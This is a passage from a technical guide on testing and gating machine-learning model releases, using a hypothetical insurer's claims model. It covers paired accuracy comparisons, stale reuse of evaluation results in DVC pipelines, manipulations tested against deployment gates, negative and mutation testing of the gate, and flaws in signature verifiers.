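The insurer can reduce the number by giving both versions the same prompts. Many prompts are easy or hard for both, so only those where one version is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Kübler and colleagues call these flips. If the versions are equally accurate, the variance of the difference is

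flip rate ÷ N

for N shared prompts, compared with 2γ(1 − γ) ÷ N for independent samples at accuracy γ. At 90% accuracy, the second numerator is 0.18. A flip rate of 10%, which Kübler and colleagues consider typical for compressed models, would reduce the requirement from 1,240 prompts per version to about 690 shared ones.

Flipped scores alone are not a reason to refuse a release. When Kübler and colleagues changed only the hardware or serving software, or repeated the run, 1.3% to 2.8% of scores flipped because of rounding differences. In one compressed model, 8.7% of scores flipped with no loss of accuracy. Their test detects a significant fall in accuracy, which suits investigating whether something broke. A release gate should instead use the same paired data with a non-inferiority bound.

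If the insurer reruns the old version on today's servers as a baseline, a serving fault may make both versions worse by the same amount, and the difference between their scores will stay near zero. The insurer should therefore also compare the results with scores saved when it approved the old version.

### Repeated attempts and gradual losses

If an engineer can rerun a failed test until it passes, the 5% error rate no longer holds. A version that is exactly 3 points worse has a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 slightly harmful candidates. Without a correction, the gate released one of them in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

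The insurer should develop new prompts on one set of examples and keep another set for the release test. If a version is refused, the insurer should test the revised version on fresh examples. It should decide in advance how to divide its permitted error rate among the attempts. The release record should include the failed attempts so that a reviewer can tell how many came before the successful one.

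Small losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 2 points would all be within a 3-point margin, but together they would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Comparing every release with the same fixed version prevents this. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* similarly refuses a model that drops by more than 5 points on any earlier release's test set.

### Test traffic and live traffic

Even a large test can miss a fault that affects few requests. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, average accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, which is within a 3-point margin. The insurer should test each group of servers separately, using realistic batch sizes and the hardware that serves customers.

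A second set of problems at Anthropic shows how test conditions can hide a fault. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in March and April 2026. One was a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline, and Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April. Two models then scored 3% lower on one evaluation in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. If the drop was 3 percentage points, a gate with a 3-point margin would have refused the change, but only if it included that evaluation.

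Another change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The change passed code reviews and several kinds of automated tests, but only a test with a real or simulated hour's pause could trigger the bug. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce quality, it has promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts.

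Testing through a different interface can also give a false result. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly gave Grok 4 the same prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, but from 70 to 75 two weeks later. Through the API, the average stayed at 24.8. The likely cause is a change to the website's configuration, though xAI published no documentation of one.

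Customers of hosted models have less control because a provider can change the serving system without changing the model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months by requesting a single token and recording the token probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes at 7 of 10 providers. These changes are inferred from the outputs, since the two providers whose replies the paper reports declined to share details.

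Requesting a fixed model version doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed between June and August even though the researchers requested the same fixed version. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single average could have hidden the change.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers test each update to a hosted model and block those that fall below their standards. This works if the provider offers the old and new versions side by side. If the provider replaces the old version without notice, the customer can only detect the change afterwards and stop using the service. An insurer that relies on a hosted model should therefore run a fixed set of prompts every day and keep an approved alternative ready. A statistically significant fall in performance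 is a reasonable trigger for the daily alarm, because the model has already passed the stricter release test. The threshold has to account for repeated testing, since a daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

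## A release gate tested against nine manipulations

The insurer's release tests need hundreds or thousands of prompts per comparison, and the insurer also wants to test the claims model for fairness, privacy and robustness. If it reran every test after every change, testing would take as much computing after a typo fix in the documentation as after a change of training data. Teams therefore reuse an earlier result when nothing that affects it seems to have changed. A fail-closed gate then has to check whether the old result still applies.

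Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, set out conditions for safe reuse, build a gate that enforces them and try to get past it in nine ways. They also measure how often public pipelines reuse outdated results. The paper is an October preprint by independent researchers.

Common pipeline tools already reuse results automatically. Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool that tracks data and models alongside code, divides a pipeline into stages such as "prepare", "train" and "evaluate". DVC skips a stage if its command, dependencies and parameters are unchanged, according to *Running pipelines*. Amazon's SageMaker has a similar feature, which AWS's *Caching pipeline steps* recommends for saving time and resources. In the public pipelines that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla studied, DVC's rule would avoid 83.4% of stage runs, and 71% of commits would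 trigger no reruns.

### When an old result still counts

Suppose the insurer's fairness service tested version 7 of the claims model and signed the result. The insurer now has a version 8 and wants to know whether the fairness test has to run again. The gate accepts the old result only if it meets six conditions:

1. The signer has authority to certify this particular test. The team that built the model would not.
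2. The rules for the test are still the current ones. If the insurer has since tightened its fairness threshold, the old result no longer counts.
3. The deployment context is the same. A pass for sorting claims doesn't carry over to a system that rejects them automatically.
4. The digests of the test's inputs match those of the new version.
5. The result has not passed its expiry date.
6. The model passed the test.

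The fourth condition does most of the work. Let D be the inputs that the insurer has declared for the fairness test, such as the model, the test data and the script. If h(x) is the digest of input x in the signed result and h′(x) its digest in version 8, the gate requires

h(x) = h′(x) for every x in D.

If D contains everything that can change the outcome, and the test always gives the same outcome for the same inputs, a rerun would only repeat the result the insurer already has, so reusing results leads to the same release decision as rerunning every test. The gate can check all six conditions, but not whether D is complete.

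It also cannot check that the test is repeatable. DVC advises users to write deterministic code if they want consistent outputs, but language model tests often involve some chance. If version 7 only just passed, it might have failed a second run, and reusing the result preserves the lucky pass until it expires.

### Ignoring the scheduler

The scheduler is a program that compares the new version with the old one and selects which tests to rerun. Suppose the insurer replaces dataset snapshot 31 with snapshot 32, and a bug makes the scheduler leave out the fairness test. If all the selected tests pass, a gate that checks only whether they passed would admit the model even though its fairness result came from the old data.

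Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate therefore ignores the scheduler's choice and takes the list of mandatory tests from the release policy. It looks for a signed result for each test and applies the six conditions itself. A faulty scheduler can still waste computing time or cause a refusal, but it can't get an outdated result through the gate.

GitHub has the same problem. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns that a status of "skipped" or "neutral" satisfies a required check. If the insurer's workflow reports the fairness test as skipped because no listed file changed, GitHub will allow the change to go ahead. The paper recommends that the check fail explicitly instead.

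### Three gates and nine manipulations

The experiment compared three gates. One relies on the scheduler, one verifies signatures and the full gate applies all six conditions. Each faced the same nine manipulations:

| Manipulation | Gate that relies on the scheduler | Signature-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset changes and the scheduler leaves out the fairness test | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
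| A result comes from a different deployment | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass after signing | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| The model team signs its own robustness pass | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
| A result is past its maximum age | Refuse | Admit | Refuse |
| The release policy changes after the tests | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| Someone submits a tier-3 system as tier 1, a lower risk class | Admit | Admit | Refuse |
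| A mandatory explainability test never ran | Admit | Refuse | Refuse |
| The fairness test's group definitions change, but nobody declared them as an input | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Manipulations refused | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The scheduler-based gate's one refusal is weak evidence that the gate works. The scheduler correctly detected that the result had expired and reran the test, and the model happened to fail the new run.

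The signature-only gate detected the edited result, the missing test and the outdated policy. It accepted the model team's robustness pass because the team's signature was valid. As with signed models, the gate has to specify which signers it accepts. For test results, it needs a separate list of signers for each test, so that the privacy team's key can't certify robustness.

All three gates also admitted two legitimate candidates and refused an unmanipulated one that failed its fairness test, so the full gate's score didn't come from refusing everything. One of the legitimate candidates changed only the documentation, and the gate admitted it with a new provenance record and reused earlier results for everything else.

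The score of eight out of nine is weak evidence of how the gate would handle real attacks, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla designed both the gate and the manipulations, and most of the manipulations break one of the conditions the gate checks. They also assume the signing keys are safe. An intruder with the fairness service's key could sign a false pass that meets all six conditions. The prototype isn't connected to a model registry, a transparency log or the software that runs pipelines, so its behaviour during an outage is unknown.

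On a laptop, the gate checked nine mandatory tests in 0.40 milliseconds or less in 95% of runs, and 1,000 tests in 45 milliseconds. Both times are well within the 10 seconds that Kubernetes allows an admission controller by default.

### The input nobody declared

The manipulation that passed every gate can happen without an attacker. Suppose the insurer's fairness test compares claimants under 65 with older ones and reads the age limit from a file called cohorts.yaml. The engineer who set up the test declared the model, the data and the script as inputs, but forgot this file. An analyst later changes the limit to 70. The digests of the declared inputs all still match, so the gate accepts a result about age groups the insurer no longer uses.

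DVC behaves the same way. In *February ’21 Community Gems*, O'Brien (2021) answers a user whose script, prepare.py, imports module.py. If the pipeline declares only prepare.py, a change to module.py doesn't trigger a rerun, and DVC returns the last result with a message that nothing has changed. DVC can run any command in any language and doesn't examine what happens inside it, so the user has to list every file the code needs. Similarly, a SageMaker step doesn't rerun when someone changes an attribute outside a fixed list for that step type, according to AWS's *Turn off step caching*.

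Ordinary software has had this problem for much longer. *Build Scripts with Perfect Dependencies* (Spall, Mitchell and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2020) reports that most build scripts omit some dependencies, which leads to incorrect outputs, and declare others they don't need, which leads to unnecessary rebuilds. A programmer who gets a strange result can usually delete everything and rebuild, but an outdated fairness result looks the same as a current one, so nobody has a reason to rebuild.

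### A replay of 38,083 commits

To find out how common the problem is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines. They didn't run the pipelines for this count. For each commit, an analyser worked out which stages DVC would rerun and which had a change in their main script, in the code it imports or in a configuration value it refers to. If DVC would have reused a stage despite such a change, they counted it as stale reuse.

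The study found stale reuse in 3.3% of commits (95% interval 2.4–4.5%), affecting 218 pipelines (31%). Code changes caused the stale reuse in 88% of the flagged commits, and changes to configuration values caused the rest. Counting changes to environment files, such as a new library version in requirements.txt, raises the share of commits to 13.2%, although the files alone don't show whether a new library version affects the result.

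Incomplete declarations are much more common than stale reuse. Of the 3,969 stages that start with a Python script, 54% had at least one undeclared code dependency in the latest version of the pipeline, and 6% didn't declare the script itself. Most of these gaps are usually harmless, because the undeclared file rarely changes without a declared one changing too. They probably persist because an engineer who sees DVC rerun the right stages for months has no reason to suspect the declared dependencies are incomplete.

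Reused evaluation stages were stale most often, at about 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for training stages and 2.0% for data-preparation stages. This is a problem for a release gate, which relies on evaluation results. Stale reuse of stages that record metrics or plots occurred in 0.9% of commits.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also ran their gate over the pipelines' histories. It admitted all 1,237 commits in which they had found stale reuse, because the signatures were valid and the declared digests matched.

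A change to an imported file doesn't necessarily change a result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 randomly chosen events by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36. In 14 of the 40, the change plausibly altered the output. For example, one developer had rewritten the system prompt of the language-model agents under test, and another had switched a text-cleaning step back on. Another 22 changes were harmless, such as new logging or an unused helper function, and the remaining four events were analyser errors. If the same share of all stale reuse matters (35%), about 1.2% of commits reused a result that was probably wrong. Because the audit covered only 40 events, the figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.7% of commits.

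They then tried to settle the question by running each event's stage twice on the old version of the code and once on the new one. If the two old runs agreed and the new one differed, the reused result was wrong. Of 40 sampled events, only three completed with matching old runs. One of these, in a pipeline that predicts which customers will leave, produced a different output on the new version. A developer had added 13 features to a configuration file that the stage read but didn't declare, so DVC would have kept the old training table without them.

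In a fourth event, the stage ran on the old version and crashed on the new one, so reuse would have certified a stage that no longer worked. Four more events gave different outputs in the two runs of the old version. The other 32 couldn't be reproduced for reasons such as missing files, missing packages and code that needed the internet. Three completed reruns are far too few to estimate a rate, so the 1.2% depends on the auditors' judgement. But the failures support the main finding, because several pipelines failed on a file or package they had never declared.

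It is unclear how far these figures apply to a company like the insurer. Public DVC projects include many student and personal ones, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub. Those 22 had a similar rate of stale reuse, 3.0%, but the interval was wide, from 0.6% to 10.3%. Also, most commits are not releases. A company might declare its inputs more carefully, or it might have a larger codebase in which more files go undeclared.

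### The Cook County property model

One affected pipeline belongs to the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses a machine-learning model to estimate the value of homes in and around Chicago. According to Posit's conference talk *Open source property assessment* (2023), the public code was the model the office ran, and the office mailed the results, with some adjustments, to taxpayers. Cook County Assessor's *model-res-avm* (2023) reports that the county has more than one million residential properties.

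The pipeline's evaluation stage compares the estimates with sale prices. For each area and class of property, it reports how consistent the assessments are and whether the model treats cheap and expensive homes alike. According to the documentation, users should run the pipeline with "dvc repro", and DVC skips stages whose parameters and input data haven't changed. Until August 2024, however, the pipeline didn't declare the scripts its stages run.

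On 24 January 2024, a developer changed one line of the R evaluation script, replacing the function pmin, which returns the smaller of two values, with pmax, which returns the larger. The line was supposed to keep zero and negative estimates out of the statistics by raising them to 1. With pmin, it instead limited every estimate to at most 1, so if the old line ran as written, a home estimated at $300,000 entered the statistics as 1.

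The correction didn't change any declared input, so "dvc repro" would have kept the statistics from the faulty script, and a gate that compares declared inputs would have accepted them. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, including 50 that involved the evaluation stage.

There is no evidence that the Cook County Assessor's office relied on outdated statistics. Its staff could force a stage to run, and the office dates its two final models for 2024 to February and March, after the correction. A newly trained model changes the evaluation stage's declared inputs, so DVC would probably have rerun the stage with the corrected line. The risk was greatest for anyone who corrected the script and then ran "dvc repro" to see the effect, because the numbers would have stayed the same.

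In August 2024, the maintainers declared each stage's script as a dependency, and the replay found no stale reuse in the 141 commits that followed. The analyser stops flagging a script once the pipeline declares it, so the drop to zero isn't very informative. It is more informative that the maintainers noticed the gap themselves and closed it two years before the study.

### Finding the missing inputs

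The replay compared several rules for deciding what to rerun. One adds to each stage's declared inputs the code that its script imports, directly or through other files. Another, a fail-closed rule, reruns the whole pipeline whenever someone changes a file that no stage has declared.

| Rule | Stages run | Commits with stale code or configuration | The same, including environment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
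| Rerun everything every time | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use declared inputs (DVC's rule) | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code offers the best trade-off, removing nearly 90% of the stale reuse while running only about 10% more stages than DVC's rule. Adding environment files means running more stages but is probably worthwhile for a release gate, for the same reasons that led to Modelstamp's version checks.

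The fail-closed rule does no better than adding imports and environment files. It also runs twice as many stages, because developers often change files that no stage has declared. The rule presumably misses some changes too, since a file that one stage declares wouldn't count as undeclared when another stage reads it without declaring it, and changing that file wouldn't trigger the full rerun. The rule is still better than nothing for a team that can't analyse its imports.

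The 0.4% calls for some caution because the analyser that adds the imports and the one used to judge the outcome both read the code without running it. Both miss modules that the program chooses while running, file paths that it computes and data outside the repository. The true rate of stale reuse is therefore higher under every rule that reuses results, and adding the imports may fix a smaller share of it than the table suggests.

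Following imports also wouldn't have helped with the insurer's age limit, because cohorts.yaml is a settings file that the script opens by name. The stale reuse that remained after adding imports came from configuration values of this kind. To find such files automatically, the insurer has to observe the test while it runs. In 2020, Spall and colleagues proposed a build system that records which files each command uses, so nobody has to list them. *Efficiently Reproducing Distributed Workflows in Notebook-based Systems* (Azaz, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to scientific notebooks. Its software intercepts a notebook's execution to find the data and packages the notebook depends on, and later reruns only the tasks whose code or inputs have changed.

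A simpler method is to run each test in a container that holds only its declared inputs. The fairness test would then crash because cohorts.yaml was missing, and the gate would refuse the release instead of overlooking the undeclared file. The engineer would have to declare the file before getting any result. The insurer also has to block network access, or the test could fetch an undeclared file from elsewhere.

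The insurer can also avoid much of the problem by rerunning every test on the final candidate before a release, which is probably practical if it releases a new model once a month. During everyday development, an engineer who tries ten small changes in a day needs fast results and can tolerate an occasional stale one.

### Rerunning a sample

Some tests are too expensive to rerun even once a month. The insurer could instead rerun a random sample of the results it reuses and compare the outputs. Suppose it reruns each reused result with probability ρ, and the same stale fairness result is due for reuse n times. The chance that no rerun catches it is

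(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

With ρ = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the stale result escapes about 12% of the time.

The formula assumes that the insurer chooses each rerun independently and that any rerun of a stale result reveals the problem. The audit suggests otherwise, since only 35% of the changes it examined plausibly altered the output. If each rerun had only a 35% chance of exposing the problem, the stale result would escape

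(1 − 0.1 × 0.35)²⁰ ≈ 49%

of the time. The formula also needs 20 opportunities, and most pipelines had fewer. The affected ones had about six commits with stale reuse on average, and 1 − 0.9⁶ is only 47%. This is close to what Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found when they simulated 10% sampling on the real histories and assumed that every stale input changes the output. At least one rerun exposed a problem in 46% of the affected pipelines.

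When teams declared each missing input only after a rerun exposed it, the number of commits with stale reuse fell by just 22%. By the time they had declared one file, developers had added other undeclared ones. Switching to automatic import analysis after the first discovery reduced the number of affected commits by 55%, and using it from the start reduced it by 87%. If a sampled rerun disagrees with the stored result, the insurer should therefore suspect the whole list of inputs, not just add the missing file.

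A disagreement can also be a false alarm. Under a strict comparison, the four events whose old versions gave two different outputs would have looked stale, although nothing had changed between the runs. When a test's results vary randomly, the insurer needs to run the old version more than once and allow for the normal spread.

Sampling evaluation stages more heavily than others would also make sense, because they made up 15% of all stages in the replay but 29% of the stale ones. For evaluations that take little compute, the insurer can turn on DVC's always_changed setting, which makes a stage run every time.

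## A test suite for a model deployment gate

The insurer's gate now checks signatures, provenance, settings and test results. If one of these checks stops working, good releases go through as before, so nobody notices. The insurer can detect the failure only by submitting a bad release on purpose. Engineers call this a negative test, and it passes only if the gate refuses the release.

The suite below was designed for the hypothetical insurer, using checks drawn from the cases in earlier sections. Nobody has run it, so the decisions in the table are requirements rather than results. Its structure follows Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, who began each scenario with a release that had complete and valid evidence.

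### One valid release and twelve bad ones

Each release consists of a model with an OpenSSF signature, a provenance attestation, a signed fairness result and a reviewed deployment file. The deployment file contains the approved digests of the server's lock file and generation settings. The insurer uses a miniature claims model of a few megabytes, so hashing takes a fraction of a second.

| What the test submits | Decision | Expected reason |
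|---|---|---|
| The valid release, unchanged (positive control) | Admit | All required checks passed |
| The signature file deleted | Refuse | Signature missing |
| One byte of the weights altered | Refuse | File digest differs from the signed list |
| A file added to the model directory | Refuse | File is not on the signed list |
| The model signed from an engineer's own account | Refuse | Signer is not authorised |
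| Another model's provenance attached | Refuse | Attestation covers a different digest |
| A model built from the branch "experiment" | Refuse | Source branch is not approved |
| Version 6, with its own valid signature | Refuse | Version is older than the current one |
| A fairness result past its expiry date | Refuse | Test result has expired |
| One package version changed in the lock file | Refuse | Lock file differs from the approved one |
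| The temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | Refuse | Generation settings differ from the approved ones |
| The valid release, with the verifier unreachable | Refuse | Verification could not run |
| The valid release, with the policy file missing or malformed | Refuse | Policy is unavailable |

In the last two rows the release is good, and the test breaks something the gate depends on. For the policy row, the insurer should test a deleted file, a file with broken syntax and an empty list of checks. The empty list may be the most dangerous, because a gate that admits a release when every listed check has passed will then admit any release. The gate should reject any policy that is missing a required check.

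Changing exactly one thing per test is hard because a bad release can fail several checks at once. The fairness result for version 6 has probably expired, so the gate would refuse that release even without a version check. The test therefore needs version 6 with a fresh fairness result. Similarly, a GitHub Actions identity includes the branch, so a model from "experiment" may already fail the signer check. To test the branch rule separately, the insurer needs a provenance record that names the wrong branch but has an authorised signature. If the lock file were inside the signed model directory, changing it would only test the file digests again.

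Creating a test case can be very tricky when all the test data has to be signed, as a talk at SigstoreCon (2024) described for two suites that test signature verifiers. The insurer can set up a separate signing identity that only the test copy of the gate trusts. It can then use that identity to sign any mixture of good and bad evidence without creating releases that the production gate would accept.

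The positive control should run both before and after the bad releases. If the verifier crashes halfway through, the gate refuses everything from then on, and only the second run of the control reveals the crash. The suite should also include harmless changes that the gate should admit, such as a documentation edit. Dhekne tested unrelated package changes for the same reason.

### What each test must assert

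The test for the altered byte might look like this in a test cluster that runs nothing else:

```python
before = observe(cluster, registry, gate)
result = submit(altered_weights)
wait(minutes=2)
after = observe(cluster, registry, gate)

assert result.decision == "refuse"
assert result.reasons == ["FILE_DIGEST_DIFFERS"]
assert after.model_loads == before.model_loads
assert after.servers == before.servers
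assert after.registry_tags == before.registry_tags
assert after.highest_version == before.highest_version
```

The first assertion should cover the exit code as well as the gate's message.

The second assertion requires a specific reason. BoringSSL's *signature algorithm tests* (2026), from Google's library for encrypted connections, normally require the error WRONG_SIGNATURE_TYPE when one side uses a signature algorithm that the other doesn't allow. In one case, with the newer ML-DSA algorithm under the older TLS 1.2 protocol, the client rejects the server's certificate first, so the test requires WRONG_CERTIFICATE_TYPE. A test that accepted any error would still pass if one check had stopped working and a later one happened to catch the problem.

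The gate should report every requirement that a release fails, as Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's does, instead of stopping at the first. The test can then check that the gate reports exactly one reason. If the gate reports two for version 6, the engineer knows that the test release has a second fault. The test should compare fixed codes rather than messages, since somebody will eventually reword the messages.

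The remaining assertions check for side effects. A refusal comes too late if the server has already loaded a malicious pickle file. A pipeline might also move the registry's "production" tag to the new model before the gate checks it. If the gate then refuses the model, any server that downloads by tag will still get it at its next restart. The two-minute wait gives a server time to start, so the insurer should set it longer than the usual startup time.

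It is easy to forget to test how the gate records the highest accepted version. Suppose an unsigned release is labelled version 999. If the gate stores that number before it checks the signature, it will refuse the unsigned release and then every genuine one, because the genuine ones will appear out of date. An intruder could block all the insurer's releases this way without getting a model admitted.

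*tuf-conformance*, a test suite for programs that use The Update Framework, has a similar design. After each run of the program, a test can check whether the update succeeded, which metadata the program now accepts as valid and which requests it made. In an early version, most of the helper functions for these checks were still missing.

Kyverno has a test command for the policy itself. An engineer lists resources and the expected result for each in a file called kyverno-test.yaml, and the command compares the expected results with the actual ones. If the engineer expects a refusal and Kyverno skips the resource, the test fails, which is useful because a skip can mean that an exception applies. The command can also check a Deployment, the usual way to describe a long-running server in Kubernetes, against a policy written for pods. It can't check for side effects, since it doesn't deploy anything.

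### Refusals that prove nothing

If the machine that runs the tests loses its connection to the registry, the command that should submit the altered weights can't fetch them and exits with an error. A test that asserts only a non-zero exit code then passes, even though the gate never checked the altered weights. Every other negative test may pass for the same reason, leaving the positive control as the only failure. An engineer who sees one failure in 13 may correctly blame the network but mistakenly keep the other 12 results. The insurer should discard the whole run if the positive control fails.

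Test releases can also become invalid over time. If a certificate in the test data expires, the gate may refuse every release for that reason, and a suite that checks only for refusals will keep passing for years.

Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing container images, used to have tests that verified existing images against the public Rekor log. *Use local services for verify tests* (cmurphy, 2024) changed two of these tests to sign a new temporary image on each run, using Sigstore services on the same machine and a mock login provider, so an outage of the public log can no longer affect them.

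### Breaking the verifier on purpose

The test with the unreachable verifier is a simple case of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break one part of a system to see how the rest responds. Disconnecting the verifier is the easiest fault to create, but programs often handle a refused connection correctly and mishandle a slow or nonsensical reply. The insurer should try several faults:

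- The verifier accepts the connection but replies only after the timeout.
- A proxy in front of the verifier returns an error page with a status code that means success.
- The verifier crashes after checking the signature but before checking the provenance.
- The reply never ends.

The Update Framework lists the last of these among the attacks it must withstand, because a very large file can interfere with the system that receives it. Its specification says that an attacker who controls the connection can always block an update, but it requires the software to detect when it cannot update. The insurer's tests should check that an outage triggers both a refusal and an alert. Otherwise the gate could refuse everything from Friday evening, and the insurer might not find out until somebody tries to ship an urgent fix.

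Each test should end by repairing the fault and submitting the valid release again. If the gate still refuses the release because it has stored the earlier error, a five-minute outage could block releases until someone restarts the gate.

### Flaws in real verifiers

A gate can apply its policy correctly and still admit a bad model because the verifier returned a wrong result. sigstore-ruby, a Ruby library that verifies Sigstore signatures, had a flaw that could cause this. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-31830 Detail* (2026), the library compared an artifact's digest with the one in the attestation, but when they differed, the calling function ignored the failed comparison and reported success. A valid attestation for one model would therefore have passed for any other. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31830* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and lists every version before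 0.2.3 as affected. Version 0.2.3 fixed it.

The insurer's suite tests for this flaw with a release that carries another model's provenance. A test with a forged signature would probably have missed it, because the fault was only in how the library handled the digest comparison.

From version 2.49.0 until the fix in 2.67.0, GitHub's command-line tool could return the exit code for success when it found no attestation, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-25204 Detail* (2025). Anyone who relied on that exit code to approve a deployment could have deployed a malicious artifact. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25204* (2025) adds that the bug occurred only when the artifact had an attestation of a different type from the one requested. If the insurer's gate had asked for provenance and the model had only a signed fairness result, the gate would have admitted the model. The simplest test for missing evidence, which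 uses a model with no attestations, would not have triggered the bug.

Cosign had almost the same flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2022-35929* (2022) reports that, before version 1.10.1, one Cosign command could accept an artifact with any validly signed attestation, even if none was of the requested type. Since this mistake has appeared in two widely used tools, the insurer should add a thirteenth bad release, with a valid fairness result and no provenance.

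The test with version 6 also has a precedent. AVID, a database of AI-related vulnerabilities, lists a 2022 flaw in go-tuf, a program that uses The Update Framework. The flaw let attackers roll a system back to outdated files, and go-tuf 0.3.0 fixed it.

The insurer can't think of every such flaw itself, but it can choose a verifier that is already tested with a conformance suite, which runs the same tests on every program that implements a standard. One test in Sigstore's suite checks whether a program fails when it receives an invalid proof that the log contains a signature. The suite focuses on complete workflows such as signing and verifying and doesn't try every possible input. The Update Framework's *TUF conformance test suite* lists programs known to pass. Cosign's developers run Sigstore's suite on every proposed change to the program, according to Debian's *conformance.yml* workflow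 file.

When programs share a test suite, a flaw in one leads to a test for all the others. In 2024, sigstore-java, the Java counterpart of the Ruby library, accepted proof of logging that belonged to a different artifact. A malicious signer with a compromised identity could have used this flaw to keep a signature out of the log, where the identity's owner might have noticed it. OSV's *sigstore-java has vulnerability with bundle verification* (2024) reports that the developers fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0 and added a conformance test for all Sigstore programs.

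The insurer needs its own test suite as well as these, because a verifier that passes every conformance test won't help if the insurer's deployment script ignores its exit code.

### Removing checks to test the suite

Even a conformance suite can contain a faulty test. In version 2.0.0, the sigstore-java developers accidentally removed a check that compares the log entry's time with the certificate. According to OSV's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime* (2026), the old conformance test for this check "was built incorrectly".

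The danger was limited because an attacker first had to steal the temporary signing key from a user's machine. The attacker could then have reused an old certificate without logging in as that user. Version 2.1.0 restored the check. Wiz's *CVE-2026-48791* reports that the conformance suite now includes a signature with a future log time, which version 2.0.0 wrongly accepts.

The insurer can use mutation testing to look for faulty tests. It copies the gate's policy, removes one check from the copy and runs the whole suite against it. At least one test should fail. If they all pass, no test depends on that check, and the insurer wouldn't notice if it disappeared from the real policy.

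The table shows how a test that asserts only a refusal could keep passing after its check has gone:

| Check removed from the copy | Test that should fail | Why the copy might refuse the release anyway |
|---|---|---|
| File digests | One byte altered | The byte was in the file's header, so the file can't load |
| Authorised signer | Signed by an engineer | The engineer's account can't upload to the registry |
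| Source branch | Built from "experiment" | The signer check already rejects that branch |
| Current version | Version 6 | Its fairness result has expired |
| Lock file | One package changed | The changed package can't be installed |

A test that also asserts the reason would fail in all five cases, as it should, because the expected reason would no longer appear.

With 12 checks to remove and 14 releases to submit each time, the insurer needs 168 submissions. At 20 seconds each, they take 56 minutes, so the insurer could run the suite every night and after each change to the policy. The insurer has to keep the weakened policies in a separate cluster without production credentials, or someone may deploy one by accident.

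Another useful variation is to loosen a check, for example by changing "every file must match" to "at least one file must match". Both rules would reject an altered release that contained only one file, so the test should alter one file in a model that has several. Other variations worth trying are accepting any branch, switching the policy to audit mode and making the error handler admit a release after a timeout.

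Mutation testing covers only checks that the policy already has. It wouldn't have revealed the undeclared age limits in the insurer's fairness test, because the policy had no check on that file to remove.

### Probing the production gate

The whole suite can pass on a test cluster while the production gate admits everything. Someone may have set the webhook's failure policy to Ignore during an incident, exempted a namespace or left the policy in audit mode. Kyverno's test command would not detect these problems, because it evaluates the policy outside the production cluster. The insurer therefore also has to submit bad releases using the same pipeline, account, namespace and admission controller as real ones.

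Such a probe must be harmless if the gate admits it. The insurer could run a tiny model that refers every claim to a human, on a server that receives no customer traffic and has no credentials. If the server starts, a separate program raises an alarm and deletes the server.

Suppose the insurer submits an unsigned probe at midnight, 06:00, noon and 18:00. If the gate stops enforcing signatures at 06:01, it admits the noon probe and the alarm goes off. The fault has then gone unnoticed for just under six hours, the longest this schedule allows. The average is three hours if faults are equally likely to start at any time.

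An unsigned probe doesn't test the version check, so the insurer needs other probes as well. It can run 11 of its 13 bad releases in production. The other two break the verifier or the policy, which would stop genuine releases, so they belong in the test cluster. Sending one of the 11 every six hours would test each only once every 66 hours, but the models are small enough to send all 11 each time. Some of them need valid signatures, which have to come from the real release workflow because production doesn't accept signatures from the test identity.

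The six-hour limit also assumes that a broken gate admits every probe. Suppose the insurer runs ten copies of its admission controller and one still has an old policy without the signature rule. If requests go to the copies at random, each unsigned probe has a one in ten chance of getting through. Four probes a day would then expose the fault on a given day with a probability of only

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

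The insurer can improve on this by probing each copy directly, as well as every namespace where a model could run.

If the scheduler that sends the probes fails, no alarm goes off, just as when the gate correctly refuses every bad release. The insurer should therefore raise an alarm whenever six and a half hours pass without a recorded refusal for the expected reason. It should also send a valid miniature release along with the bad ones, to check that the gate still admits good models.

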